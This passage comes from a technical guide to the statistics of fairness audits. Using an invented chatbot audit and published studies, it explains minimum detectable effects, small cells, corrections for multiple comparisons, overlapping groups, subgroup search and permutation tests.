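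The auditor can also choose an effect size first and calculate the sample size needed to detect it. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% after correction requires about 170 conversations per cell, or 6,800 in total. If that is too many, the auditor can collect data in two rounds. Suppose the auditor treats the first 2,000 conversations as exploratory, picks the five most worrying cells and collects 400 new conversations for each. If the auditor tests those cells on the new data alone and corrects for five tests, the minimum detectable effect is about five percentage points. The drawback is that a badly served cell that happened to look fine in the first round is not retested.

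### When only some of the cases count

Many measures use only some of the users in each cell. Suppose the auditor measures how often the chatbot recognises that a user is in crisis. If the usual figure is 70% and ten of the 50 users in a cell are in crisis, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or 14.5 points, and the minimum detectable effect is 41 points. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* includes a simulation of this problem in which one group's true positive rate was 15 points too low. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five positive cases, and in about 95% when it had 120.

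Roy and colleagues show how misleading raw gaps can be when positives are scarce. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compared a model's errors across 15 single traits and three pairs of traits. They measure disparity as the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. They calculate the minimum detectable effect as 2.80 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is an assumed rate of 0.30 and *n* is the number of positives in the trait's smallest cell. The 2 under the square root accounts for sampling error in both groups being compared. The table applies this formula to some of their results.

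| Trait | Largest gap | Positives in smallest cell | Minimum detectable effect | Gap divided by minimum | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race by insurance | 0.703 | 3 | 1.05 | 0.67 | not tested |
| Insurance | 0.509 | 39 | 0.29 | 1.75 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 123 | 0.16 | 1.13 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0 of 16 |
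| Sex | 0.034 | 149 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0 of 16 |

The combination of race and insurance had the largest gap, but its smallest cell had only three positives, so its minimum detectable effect is above 1, which is larger than any possible gap between two rates. Roy and colleagues did not test the combinations because they had not set a minimum cell size in advance. They link the larger gaps in combined groups to compound disadvantage. Chance is at least as good an explanation for much of the difference, since a cell with three positives can only have a true positive rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and the combination has 14 cells.

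Among the 15 single traits, the size of the gap correlated only moderately with the number of diseases showing a significant result (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable effect raised the correlation to 0.78. Fifteen traits are too few to estimate the improvement precisely, but an improvement makes sense, and the adjustment explains why race had significant results for fewer diseases than food security despite a larger gap.

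The ratio works better for ranking traits than as a pass/fail threshold. Seven traits had gaps below the formula's minimum but were still significant in all 16 diseases. One reason is that the formula assumes both groups are as small as the smallest cell, although the comparison group is usually much larger.

### Minimum cell sizes

Some groups are so small that almost no result would count as evidence. Ferrara's thesis, which reprints the size-adaptive test, shows how extreme a small group's results must be for the test to reject equal treatment. In a group of ten people, at least six must receive a negative decision if the overall rate of negative decisions is 30%. The number rises to eight at an overall rate of 40% and nine at 50%. At 90%, where the minimum group size is 35, even ten out of ten is not enough. These thresholds are the least extreme results that could be significant. The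 minimum detectable effect is a higher bar, because it is the true gap that would usually produce a significant result.

The boundary is less reliable for rare harms. For small groups, the test starts from a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If 10% of all responses are unsafe, a cell of one unsafe conversation would count as a significant disparity. An exact binomial test is stricter and requires four unsafe responses in a cell of ten, or six after correction for 40 tests. Ferrara allows for priors based on earlier results, and an auditor of rare harms should probably use one.

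Auditors often avoid such problems by setting a minimum group size, but common minimums are a poor guide to how uncertain a group's result is. In New York, DCWP lets auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. In a sample of 100,000 people, an auditor can therefore skip a group of 1,900, which is large enough to test. In a sample of 200, the auditor must include a group of four. Each cell in the invented audit holds 2.5% of the conversations. Adding one more yes-or-no trait would halve that to 1.25%, and the auditor could then exclude every cell.

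A minimum count is better if it applies to each outcome, not just to the total number of conversations. Ferrara and colleagues set the minimum at 30 for each outcome, both inside and outside the group, and use the small-sample test for groups below it instead of dropping them. At a 10% unsafe rate, a group needs about 300 conversations before the auditor can expect 30 unsafe ones.

The stronger objection to minimum sizes is moral, because a rule that drops the smallest groups leaves the people in them with no standard of fairness. Himmelreich and colleagues object even to a lower standard for small groups. They also reject any metric that makes a system look fairer merely because someone has deleted data about group membership. Excluding groups below a minimum size has this flaw, since with a minimum of 30 records, a developer with 31 from a badly served group could pass the audit by deleting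 two.

A minimum size is easier to defend when auditors use it to choose which cells to test but still report the cells they leave out. The auditor can decide what gap would matter, say ten points, and then mark as unresolved every cell whose minimum detectable effect is larger than that. The auditor keeps those cells in the results and states in the plan what will happen to them next. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests collecting more data, pooling groups, or turning to other evidence, such as how the system makes its decisions and which features it uses.

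### Sampling rare groups more heavily

The most direct remedy for small cells is to collect more cases from rare groups than their share of the population would yield. Take the earlier example of unequal cells, and suppose that 20 groups each make up 4.5% of users and another 20 each make up 0.5%. A random sample of 2,000 conversations gives the large groups about 90 each and the small ones about 10. Sampling 50 from every group instead changes the standard errors as follows:

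| | Random sample (points) | 50 from every group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Each small group | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| Each large group | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| All users together | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The small groups gain far more precision than the others lose. But the auditor must now weight each group by its real share of users when calculating the overall rate or the rate for everyone outside a cell. Without weighting, these rates would reflect the makeup of the sample instead of the makeup of the users.

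Finding the extra cases may be hard. In the two face collections that Buolamwini and Gebru considered, darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images, according to Barocas and colleagues. Recruiting people directly lets the auditor ask which groups they belong to instead of guessing, but it is the slowest and most expensive option. It also places the greatest burden on people who are already disadvantaged, because they have to supply the data that might show the system is failing them. Auditors of language models can generate additional test conversations instead, but these are not always independent.

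## Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who runs 40 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, should expect two false flags even if the chatbot treats everyone alike. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false flags is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, so the chance of at least one is 87%. In general, *m* independent tests at level α produce at least one false flag with probability 1 − (1 − α)*ᵐ*.

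Comparing every cell with every other cell makes this far worse. Forty cells form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, so the auditor should expect 39 false flags and is almost certain to get at least one. Correcting for 780 tests also makes real disparities harder to detect. Two cells of 50 conversations would have to differ by about 24 percentage points to count as significant, compared with about 14 points for a cell tested against everyone outside it, after correction for 40 tests.

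Very small cells produce the most extreme chance results. Suppose each cell has only five conversations and the true unsafe rate is 10%. A given cell has a 0.9% chance of three or more unsafe responses, so an auditor who looked at that cell alone would find the result convincing. But with 40 such cells, at least one has three or more in about 29% of audits. The auditor would then report an unsafe rate of at least 60% for a group whose true rate is 10%.

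### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose an auditor tests eight cells of another chatbot and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Without correction, the first five fall below 0.05. The three standard corrections replace 0.05 with stricter limits:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
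| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.480 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.740 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the limit for every cell. Here the limit is 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625, and only the first cell passes. The method keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 0.05 because the chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which here is 8 × 0.00625 = 0.05. In the invented audit, the correction cuts the family-wise error rate from 63% to 4%.

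Holm's method controls the same error but raises the limit at each step. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 8, the next with 0.05 / 7, then 0.05 / 6, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. The second p-value, 0.007, is below its limit of 0.0071, but the third exceeds its limit, so the auditor flags only the first two cells.

To see why this is safe, suppose that five of the eight cells have no real disparity. Holm's method can flag at most three cells before it reaches the first of those five, so the limit at that point is at most 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. A false flag therefore requires one of the five to have a p-value below 0.01, and the chance of that is at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. Holm's method flags every cell that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, with the same guarantee, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity.

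The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead. Its limit for the cell at rank *k* is *k* × 0.05 / 8. The auditor finds the last cell on the list that meets its limit, then flags that cell and all those above it. Here that is the fourth cell, whose p-value of 0.024 is below its limit of 0.025. The third cell is also flagged, even though its p-value is above its limit.

The limits rise with rank because the method allows more false flags when there are more flags in total. Eight cells with no real disparity would produce, on average, at most 8 × 0.025 = 0.2 p-values below 0.025, which is 5% of the four flags. If no cell has a real disparity, every flag is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The method therefore protects a completely fair chatbot from false flags as well as Bonferroni does, and is more lenient only when some disparities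 are real.

The gain in power depends on how many cells have real problems. Suppose that ten of the 40 cells in an audit have a true unsafe rate of 20% and the other 30 have a rate of 10%, and that the auditor tests each cell against a known rate of 10%. With 50 conversations per cell, Bonferroni finds about two of the ten on average. Holm does no better, because after two flags its limit has risen only from 0.00125 to 0.00132. Benjamini-Hochberg finds about four if the auditor accepts a false discovery rate of 10%. Without correction, the auditor would find between five and six.

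Which error rate to control depends on how the result will be used. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish flagging a group for investigation from certifying that a system serves it adequately. They control the false discovery rate for flags and the stricter family-wise error rate for certificates, because a false certificate can leave people exposed to harm that nobody is looking for. Flags that lead to changes in the chatbot without further investigation should also meet the stricter standard.

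Certification requires far more data. Suppose the auditor wants to certify cells as having unsafe rates below 15%, with at most a 5% chance of any false certificate among 40 cells. A cell with no unsafe responses in 50 conversations passes, because the upper limit on its true rate is 12.5%. With one unsafe response, the upper limit is nearly 17%, and the cell fails.

### When groups overlap

The 40 cells in the invented audit share no conversations, but an auditor who also tests single traits and pairs of traits has 89 groups, and each conversation counts in seven of them. An unlucky run of unsafe responses to older women raises the rate for women, for older people and for several smaller groups at once.

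The guarantees of Bonferroni and Holm hold under any overlap between groups, because the chance of at least one false flag is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the tests are independent. Himmelreich and colleagues, however, recommend Bonferroni only for groups with independent membership and leave overlapping groups as an open problem. Overlap does reduce power. False flags tend to occur together, so fewer audits have any, and a limit that assumes the worst case is stricter than necessary.

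An and Kim (2025), in *Beg to DIFfer*, evaluated the Bonferroni correction on simulated educational tests, where analysts check whether a question is unfairly hard for some groups. They simulated 1,000 test-takers answering 20 unbiased questions, then compared groups by race, by income and by the two combined. Bonferroni kept the family-wise error rate below the intended 5%, and it became more conservative as the high-income and White groups overlapped more. An and Kim's alternative is to simulate many unbiased data sets with the same mix of people, record the smallest p-value in each, and use the 5th percentile of those values as the significance threshold. This threshold accounts for the overlap, and it brought the error rate to about 5%. Shuffling group labels and recording the largest gap each time accounts for overlap in a similar way.

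Overlap also causes a problem that no correction for multiple tests can solve. In a second set of simulations, one question was biased by income but not by race. The tests for race flagged it too, most often when race and income were closely linked. An and Kim call this "signal interference". It can also happen in a chatbot audit. Suppose the unsafe rate is 20% for women over 60 and 10% for everyone else. If a quarter of the women are over 60, the rate for all women is 12.5%. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, an uncorrected test would flag women in about four audits out of ten. The flag would be statistically correct, since women's average rate is higher, but it would mislead the developer about which group is affected.

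An and Kim propose estimating the income bias, simulating data that contain it, and flagging race only if the observed gap is larger than the simulations produce. But the analyst has to name the likely source of bias first. Choosing it because it came out significant tends to exaggerate its effect, and the method can then attribute a real effect of race to income.

Cherian and Candès proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg method still keeps the expected share of false flags within its target when groups overlap, if the outcome is yes or no, as with safe and unsafe responses. The proof assumes large samples and a known reference rate. When they tried the method on census data with a reference rate estimated from the sample, the share of false flags stayed well below the 10% target. This was a fairly easy test, because few groups were right at the threshold, where false flags are most likely.

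The number of flags may still overstate the number of separate problems. In COMPAS, the criminal justice data set, Cherian and Candès looked for groups in which a "high-risk" label was less often followed by a new offence. They flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. These groups are nested, so the three flags may reflect one problem. Overlapping flags can also make room for false ones. If one real disparity produces ten flags, a 10% false discovery rate allows a false flag about an unrelated group.

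### Searching for the worst-served group

Some audits have no fixed list of groups and search for whichever one the system treats worst, which amounts to making a huge number of comparisons. Suppose the auditor of the invented chatbot sorts the 40 cells by unsafe rate and compares the worse half with the better half. Even though the chatbot has no disparity, the two halves, with 1,000 conversations each, would typically differ by nearly seven percentage points, and an ordinary test would give a p-value below one in a million.

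Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that no imperfect system can be fair to every conceivable group, because it is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. They audit only groups that a simple rule can describe, such as a combination of traits or a weighted score. Their audit looks for a rule that predicts the system's decisions from protected traits alone, since such a rule also describes a group that the system treats differently. No known method is guaranteed to find the worst group efficiently, but ordinary machine-learning methods often do well in practice.

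Kearns and colleagues call a system γ-fair if, for every group *g* in the search,

share of the population in *g* × |rate in *g* − overall rate| ≤ γ

For false positive rates, the share counts only group members whose true outcome is negative. The weighting keeps small groups from dominating the search by chance. For a cell with 50 of the 2,000 conversations, weighting cuts the standard error from 4.2 points to about 0.1. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) defends the weighting for this reason.

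But the weighting also discounts real harm to small groups, which is why Himmelreich and colleagues object to it. Suppose one chatbot's responses to a cell of 50 are all unsafe, while its unsafe rate for everyone else is 10%. Its weighted gap is 2.2 points. A second chatbot with unsafe rates of 20% for women and 10% for men would have a weighted gap of 2.5 points, so the audit would rank it as less fair.

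Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) raised this objection early, in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, with an example in which 80% of a majority but only 10% of a minority get a favourable decision. The minority's weighted gap is 0.175 if it makes up half the population, 0.063 if it makes up a tenth and 0.007 if it makes up a hundredth, although its members' chances never change. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the weight also loses the mathematical guarantee that results from a sample hold for the population.

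Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, propose limiting the share of people who face discrimination above a stated level. This limit is easier to interpret than a weighted gap, but if a group is small enough, all its members can still face discrimination above that level without the limit being exceeded.

The objection seems right to me as a matter of fairness. How well a system should treat a group doesn't depend on how much data an auditor has about it, but the weighting ties the two together. One way to separate them is Cherian and Candès's method, which weights groups by size while calculating the margins of error, because the calculation is unstable otherwise, and then undoes the weighting. A small group gets a wide margin of error but faces the same standard as every other group.

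### Finding groups on one half of the data and confirming them on the other

The safest way to test a group found by a search is to use data that played no part in finding it. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data, using an algorithm to pick a manageable list of groups from one part, and testing those groups on the other part with the usual correction. A high rate that arose by chance in the first part does not carry over to the second. If the invented audit is split in half, each cell has 25 conversations in each half. The worst cell in the first half will typically have six unsafe responses, a rate of 24%, but its expected rate in the second half is still 10%.

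*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The researchers trained the model on about 179,000 images and used an algorithm to sort another 22,263 into 15 groups by their visual features and the model's predictions, without using traits such as age or sex. They then assigned 22,281 unused images to the same groups, compared each group with all the other images and applied a Bonferroni correction.

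Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 groups, and sensitivity (the share of enlarged hearts that the model detects) differed significantly in seven. One group, made up largely of men with a high body mass index, had a sensitivity of only 10%. Groups based on recorded information such as sex, race and camera angle differed less, with sensitivity between 39% and 60%.

These gaps also appeared in new images, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but that doesn't show that the groups are meaningful. The algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups, and the most extreme one consisted mainly of images that the model had labelled positive. Almost by definition, such a group will have a sensitivity near 100% and a very high rate of false alarms. In this group, the model detected 98% of enlarged hearts and mislabelled 98% of normal ones. Several other groups had no clear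 description in terms of patients or equipment. A doctor could still send those images for a second opinion, but it would be hard to say who was being treated unfairly.

Splitting also reduces power, and for a fixed list of cells it is usually worse than testing every cell on the full data. Suppose the auditor of the invented chatbot picks five cells from the first half and tests them on the second. With 25 conversations per cell in that half and a correction for five tests, the minimum detectable effect is about 20 points. Testing all 40 cells on the full data, with a correction for 40 tests, lowers it to 17. Splitting makes sense when there are too many possible groups to list, or when new data are cheap to collect. In a chatbot audit, all of a user's conversations should go into the same half, or the second half will partly repeat the first.

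### Testing against a tolerance instead of zero

A correction for many tests does not screen out gaps that are real but trivial. If two groups have true unsafe rates of 10% and 11%, the difference would be significant more often than not with 10,000 conversations from each group. An auditor can instead decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and test whether the true gap exceeds it.

A tolerance also reduces false flags. Suppose the auditor accepts rates up to five points above a known reference rate of 10%. In a single test at the 5% level, a cell of 50 responses then needs at least 13 unsafe ones to be flagged as having a rate above 15%. If every cell's true rate is 10%, the chance of at least one false flag among 40 cells is only 4%, with no further correction. But if every cell's true rate is exactly 15%, which is still acceptable, the chance is about 70%, so the auditor still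 needs to correct for the number of tests.

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) developed separate tests for formal findings and early warnings. The certification test is used to formally establish that a system has violated the tolerance. Its cut-off is set for a group whose true gap lies exactly at the tolerance, the acceptable case most likely to cause a false alarm. The two screening tests, used for early warnings, miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms.

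The simulated audits covered 26 separate groups, with 1,000 cases in total. Each test was combined with the Benjamini-Hochberg method at a 5% target. The outcome was a score with a standard deviation of 1, and the tolerance was 0.25. In the simulations below, every group had the same acceptable gap, so any flag was false. The figures show how often an audit produced at least one false flag.

| True gap in every group | Certification test | Screening test | Stronger screening test | Ordinary *t*-test |
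|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 23% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 23% | 38% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 18% | 70% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 27% | 90% | 3% |

Each figure comes from 100 simulated audits, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. With skewed data, the certification test again stayed at or below 5%, while the screening tests ranged from 25% to 85%.

The screening tests produce some false alarms by design. Both tests include a comparison between two random halves of the same group, which have no true difference. For a group well within the tolerance, the result depends almost entirely on this comparison, so about 5% of such groups get flagged at random in large samples. The Benjamini-Hochberg method should still limit these flags, but it needs p-values near zero to be accurate, and with only about 38 cases per group, they probably aren't. Tang and colleagues don't claim that combining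 the tests with this method controls false flags.

The screening tests find more violations. When half of the groups exceeded the tolerance by 0.25, the stronger screening test detected 58% of the violations and the certification test detected 19%. On average, 16% of the stronger test's flags were false, compared with 4% for the certification test. The higher rate might be acceptable if a flag only leads to more data collection. None of these simulations used yes-or-no outcomes or overlapping groups, so an auditor of unsafe-response rates should run a similar simulation before relying on the certification test.

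The verdict also depends on the tolerance. In COMPAS, a "high-risk" label was more often followed by a new offence for Black defendants than for white ones. Using their certification test, Tang and colleagues found with 90% confidence that this gap was at least 2.5 points. That lower bound is enough to establish a violation if the tolerance is one point, but not if it is three.

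## Running a permutation baseline step by step

If a chatbot treats everyone alike, it makes no difference to the results which users belong to which group, so shuffling the group labels shows how large a gap chance alone produces. The procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate the summary metric named in the plan, such as the highest cell rate minus the lowest, from the real data.
2. Keep the results in their original order and shuffle the users' traits across them. Each user's age, gender and ethnic group move together as one label.
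3. Recalculate the metric in exactly the same way and record it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, for example 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles in which the metric is at least as large as in the real data. Add one to this count and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.

Shuffling the traits together keeps every cell at its real size. If the auditor shuffled age and gender separately, a data set with only a few older men could end up with many, and the baseline would no longer match the cell sizes in the audit.

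The method requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of the data if the null hypothesis holds. It does not require a normal distribution or a formula for the metric. The cases in the invented audit are exchangeable if its 2,000 conversations come from 2,000 different users. Repeated prompts or several conversations per user would violate exchangeability, and a later section covers the changes they require.

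Suppose that the worst cell in the invented audit has 12 unsafe responses out of 50 (24%) and the best has one (2%), a gap of 22 points. The shuffled gaps average about 18 points. Under the studentized range, the standard distribution for the gap between the highest and lowest of several groups, 5% of shuffled gaps should exceed 5.5 standard errors, or about 23 points. Rates in cells of 50 move in steps of two points, so in practice about 13% of shuffles reach 22 points and slightly under 5% reach 24. The p-value is therefore about 0.13, which means that the gap is not unusually large for chance alone, even though it looks alarming.

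Cells of unequal size need no special treatment, because each shuffle reproduces the noise of the small cells. In the earlier example with 20 cells of 90 conversations and 20 cells of 10, the shuffled gaps would average about 30 points.

### Why the p-value needs the extra one

The real arrangement of labels counts as one of the possible arrangements, so 9,999 shuffles give 10,000 in all. If the chatbot has no disparity, the real arrangement is no more likely than any other to have the largest gap. That will happen by chance once in 10,000 audits, so the smallest p-value the auditor can justify is 0.0001. Leaving the real arrangement out of the count would give a p-value of zero whenever no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one.

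*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) calculates the effect of this mistake. For a single test at the 5% level, the actual false positive rate is 9.5% with 20 shuffles but only 5.1% with 1,000. The problem is much worse with many tests. In the paper's example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, and these will remain significant after any correction because zero is below every threshold. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which adding one makes the p-value exact, and notes that including the original arrangement among the shuffles is equivalent.

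The number of shuffles also limits the precision of the p-value. Near 0.05, a p-value has a standard error of about 0.007 with 999 shuffles and about 0.002 with 9,999. An auditor who tests 40 cells separately with a Bonferroni correction needs at least 799 shuffles, because with fewer, no p-value can be as low as the corrected threshold of 0.00125.

### One threshold for all the cells

A large gap between the highest and lowest cells may indicate a problem somewhere, but when cells differ in size, the gap can fail to reveal a real one. Suppose one cell with 90 responses has a true unsafe rate of 25%, more than four standard errors above the 10% rate in every other cell. The lowest cell is usually a small one with no unsafe responses, so the gap between the two is about 25 points. Chance alone produces an average gap of 30 points, so a permutation test on the raw gap would usually miss the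 problem.

The statisticians Westfall and Young developed a method that avoids this and also identifies the cells. For each cell, the auditor takes the gap between its rate and everyone else's and divides that gap by its standard error. The auditor does the same in every shuffle but records only the largest absolute value. The 95th percentile of these values becomes the threshold for every cell in the real data.

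*Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain imaging paper, explains that a single threshold works because an audit has at least one false flag exactly when its largest chance result exceeds the threshold. If the largest value exceeds the threshold in 5% of shuffles, the family-wise error rate is 5%. The auditor can also give each cell its own corrected p-value. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* defines this as the share of shuffles whose largest value exceeds the cell's own value. This calculation also includes the extra one.

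In the invented audit, at least one cell has 12 or more unsafe responses in about 11% of shuffles, and 13 or more in about 3%, so a cell needs at least 13 to count as significant. Bonferroni with exact probabilities gives the same threshold, because these cells do not overlap. Bonferroni with the bell curve would be too lenient, because it would flag a cell with 12 unsafe responses, whose gap of 3.3 standard errors exceeds the limit of 3.23.

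A permutation test improves on Bonferroni when groups overlap. If an auditor adds all single traits and pairs of traits to the 40 cells, there are 89 groups, and the Bonferroni threshold is 3.45 standard errors. The shuffled threshold must lie between that and the 3.2 needed for the 40 cells alone. Each shuffle moves whole users, so the groups overlap as they do in the real data.

Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, show how much overlap can matter in an extreme case. If 100 tests form ten blocks, and the tests within a block always give the same result, they amount to only ten tests. The correct p-value threshold is then about 0.005, whereas Bonferroni would use 0.0005. They also proved that no other single threshold does noticeably better when there are very many tests, few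 real effects, and overlap only within small blocks. Their version puts cells of different sizes on the same scale by recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest standardized gap.

For unsafe-response rates, the auditor can use the overall rate, rather than each cell's own rate, when computing each cell's standard error. With its own rate, a cell with no unsafe responses seems to have almost no sampling error, so its standardized gap becomes enormous. Such cells turn up often in shuffles and would push the threshold so high that the auditor would miss real problems.

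### When one group really does differ

The threshold is guaranteed only if the chatbot treats every group alike. If one group truly differs, shuffling spreads its results across all the others, and the shuffled data may no longer show how much the unaffected cells vary by chance.

Suppose half of the 2,000 conversations come from one large group with a true unsafe rate of 1%. The other half come from 20 cells of 50, each with a true rate of 19%. The overall rate is 10%, so every shuffled cell has a rate of about 10%. If the auditor compares every pair of groups, the shuffles give a threshold of 22 points for the largest gap. But rates near 19% vary more than rates near 10%. The gap between the highest and lowest of the 20 small cells, which all have the same true rate, will reach 22 points in more than 40% of audits.

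The guarantee that applies when there are no real differences is called *weak control* of the family-wise error rate. *Strong control* limits false flags among the unaffected cells even when other cells differ. Meinshausen and colleagues explain that the Westfall-Young method provides strong control if the p-values of the unaffected cells behave the same way whether or not other cells differ, a condition called subset pivotality. The example violates this condition, but the auditor can solve the problem here by setting the large group aside and shuffling the remaining 1,000 conversations among the 20 cells.

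Geneticists face a similar difficulty when they look for combinations of gene variants that raise disease risk. *AprioriGWAS, a New Pattern Mining Strategy for Detecting Genetic Variants* warns that an ordinary shuffle exaggerates the significance of any combination that includes a variant with a strong effect of its own. Similarly, if a chatbot serves all women badly, an audit could flag many combinations that include women. A test for an effect of the combination itself therefore needs a null hypothesis that keeps the effects of single traits.

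### Equal rates and equal distributions

A shuffle tests whether the groups' results come from the same distribution, but auditors usually want to know something narrower, such as whether their averages are equal. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) showed that confusing the two can produce far too many false positives.

For a single yes-or-no outcome, the two questions are the same, because the unsafe rate determines the whole distribution of safe and unsafe responses. Two groups with equal rates therefore have equal distributions, and the invented audit avoids this problem as long as every group has the same rate.

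It is different for a harm score that a grader assigns on a scale, because two groups can have the same average but a different spread. Call the group sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ and the variances of their scores σ₁² and σ₂². The difference between the two observed averages then has this variance:

true variance = σ₁²/*n*₁ + σ₂²/*n*₂

Shuffling draws both groups from the combined data. If the averages are equal, the combined variance is the average of σ₁² and σ₂², weighted by group size:

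combined variance = (*n*₁σ₁² + *n*₂σ₂²)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Each shuffled group has this variance, so the difference between their averages has the combined variance times (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂). This simplifies to:

variance under shuffling = σ₁²/*n*₂ + σ₂²/*n*₁

The variance of the shuffled gaps is approximately what you get by dividing each group's variance by the other group's size. It matches the true variance of the gap only if the groups are equally large or equally spread out. Suppose a cell has 50 users whose harm scores have a standard deviation of 3, and the other 1,950 users' scores have a standard deviation of 1. The true standard error of the gap is 0.42, but the shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.16. A test at the 5% level would then report a difference in average harm in about 47% of audits when there is none. If the small cell had the narrower spread, the test would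 almost never report a difference and would miss many real ones.

The remedy is to *studentize* the gap, or divide it by a standard error that uses each group's own variance, both in the real data and in every shuffle. In large samples, the result follows the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, whatever the spread of the original scores, so the shuffled values are again a fair comparison. For metrics without a formula for the standard error, DiCiccio and colleagues estimate it with the bootstrap. Repeating the bootstrap within every shuffle is slow, so their software runs it only on the real data and divides the shuffled gaps by their standard deviation. Anyone who copies their published pseudocode should check the final step, which counts the shuffles below the observed value, whereas a p-value is calculated from those at or above it.

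Rates that use only some of the cases can fail in the same way, even though each case has a yes-or-no outcome. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated a classifier that missed 10% of positives in each of two groups of 200. One group had about 160 positives and the other about 40. The true standard error of the gap in miss rates is √(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/160 + 1/40)), or 5.3 points. Shuffling gives each group about 100 positives, which lowers the standard error to 4.2 points. The bell curve predicts that a test at the 5% level will then raise a false alarm about 12% of the time, and the simulations agree:

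| Method | False alarms in 10,000 simulations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffle | 12.16% |
| Shuffle with studentized gap | 4.86% |
| Basic bootstrap | 10.78% |

A second remedy is to shuffle the positives only among positives and the negatives only among negatives, so that each group keeps its real number of positives. DiCiccio and colleagues note that this test is exact if the positives in both groups have the same distribution of features, and so do the negatives. An auditor measuring how often a chatbot recognises a crisis would shuffle traits only among users who are in crisis. For refusals of harmless requests, the auditor would leave harmful requests out of the shuffle.

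The problem has affected real auditing software. DiCiccio and colleagues tested FairTest, an open-source package that shuffles data to test whether a model's errors correlate with a protected trait. In one simulation, the errors were more spread out at low values of the trait but had no correlation with it. FairTest reported a correlation in 75% of runs, and the studentized version in 4%. In another simulation, the errors depended on the trait through their spread. FairTest detected this dependence in 1% of runs, below the 5% expected from random guessing. The studentized version did no better than guessing, because correlation is a poor measure of that kind of dependence.

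### Repeating the search in every shuffle

Shuffling can also correct an audit that searches for the worst-served group, if the auditor repeats the search after each shuffle. In the earlier example, the auditor sorts the 40 cells by unsafe rate, and an ordinary test finds a highly significant difference between the worse half and the better half. If the auditor shuffles the labels and sorts the cells again each time, the shuffled halves differ by about seven points, as the real halves do, so the difference is no longer significant. Keeping the original halves fixed while shuffling would ignore the search, as the ordinary test does.

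*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2026) applies this principle to a much larger search, using a method called Conditional Bias Scan. The auditor chooses a protected class, such as Black defendants. The method uses comparable people outside the class to estimate what result each member would have without bias. It then searches for the subgroup with the highest score, which reflects both how far actual results depart from these estimates and how many people are in the subgroup. Two genders, two age bands, two types of charge and three levels of criminal record give 189 possible subgroups, since each subgroup can include one or more values of each trait.

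Boxer, McFowland and Neill describe the permutation test in their 2023 preprint. They repeatedly shuffle membership of the protected class, rerun the entire search each time and record the best score. The subgroup found in the real data is significant if its score exceeds 95% of those best scores. A single scan of COMPAS, the criminal justice data set, took about 90 seconds, so 999 shuffles, each with its own search, would take roughly a day on one processor.

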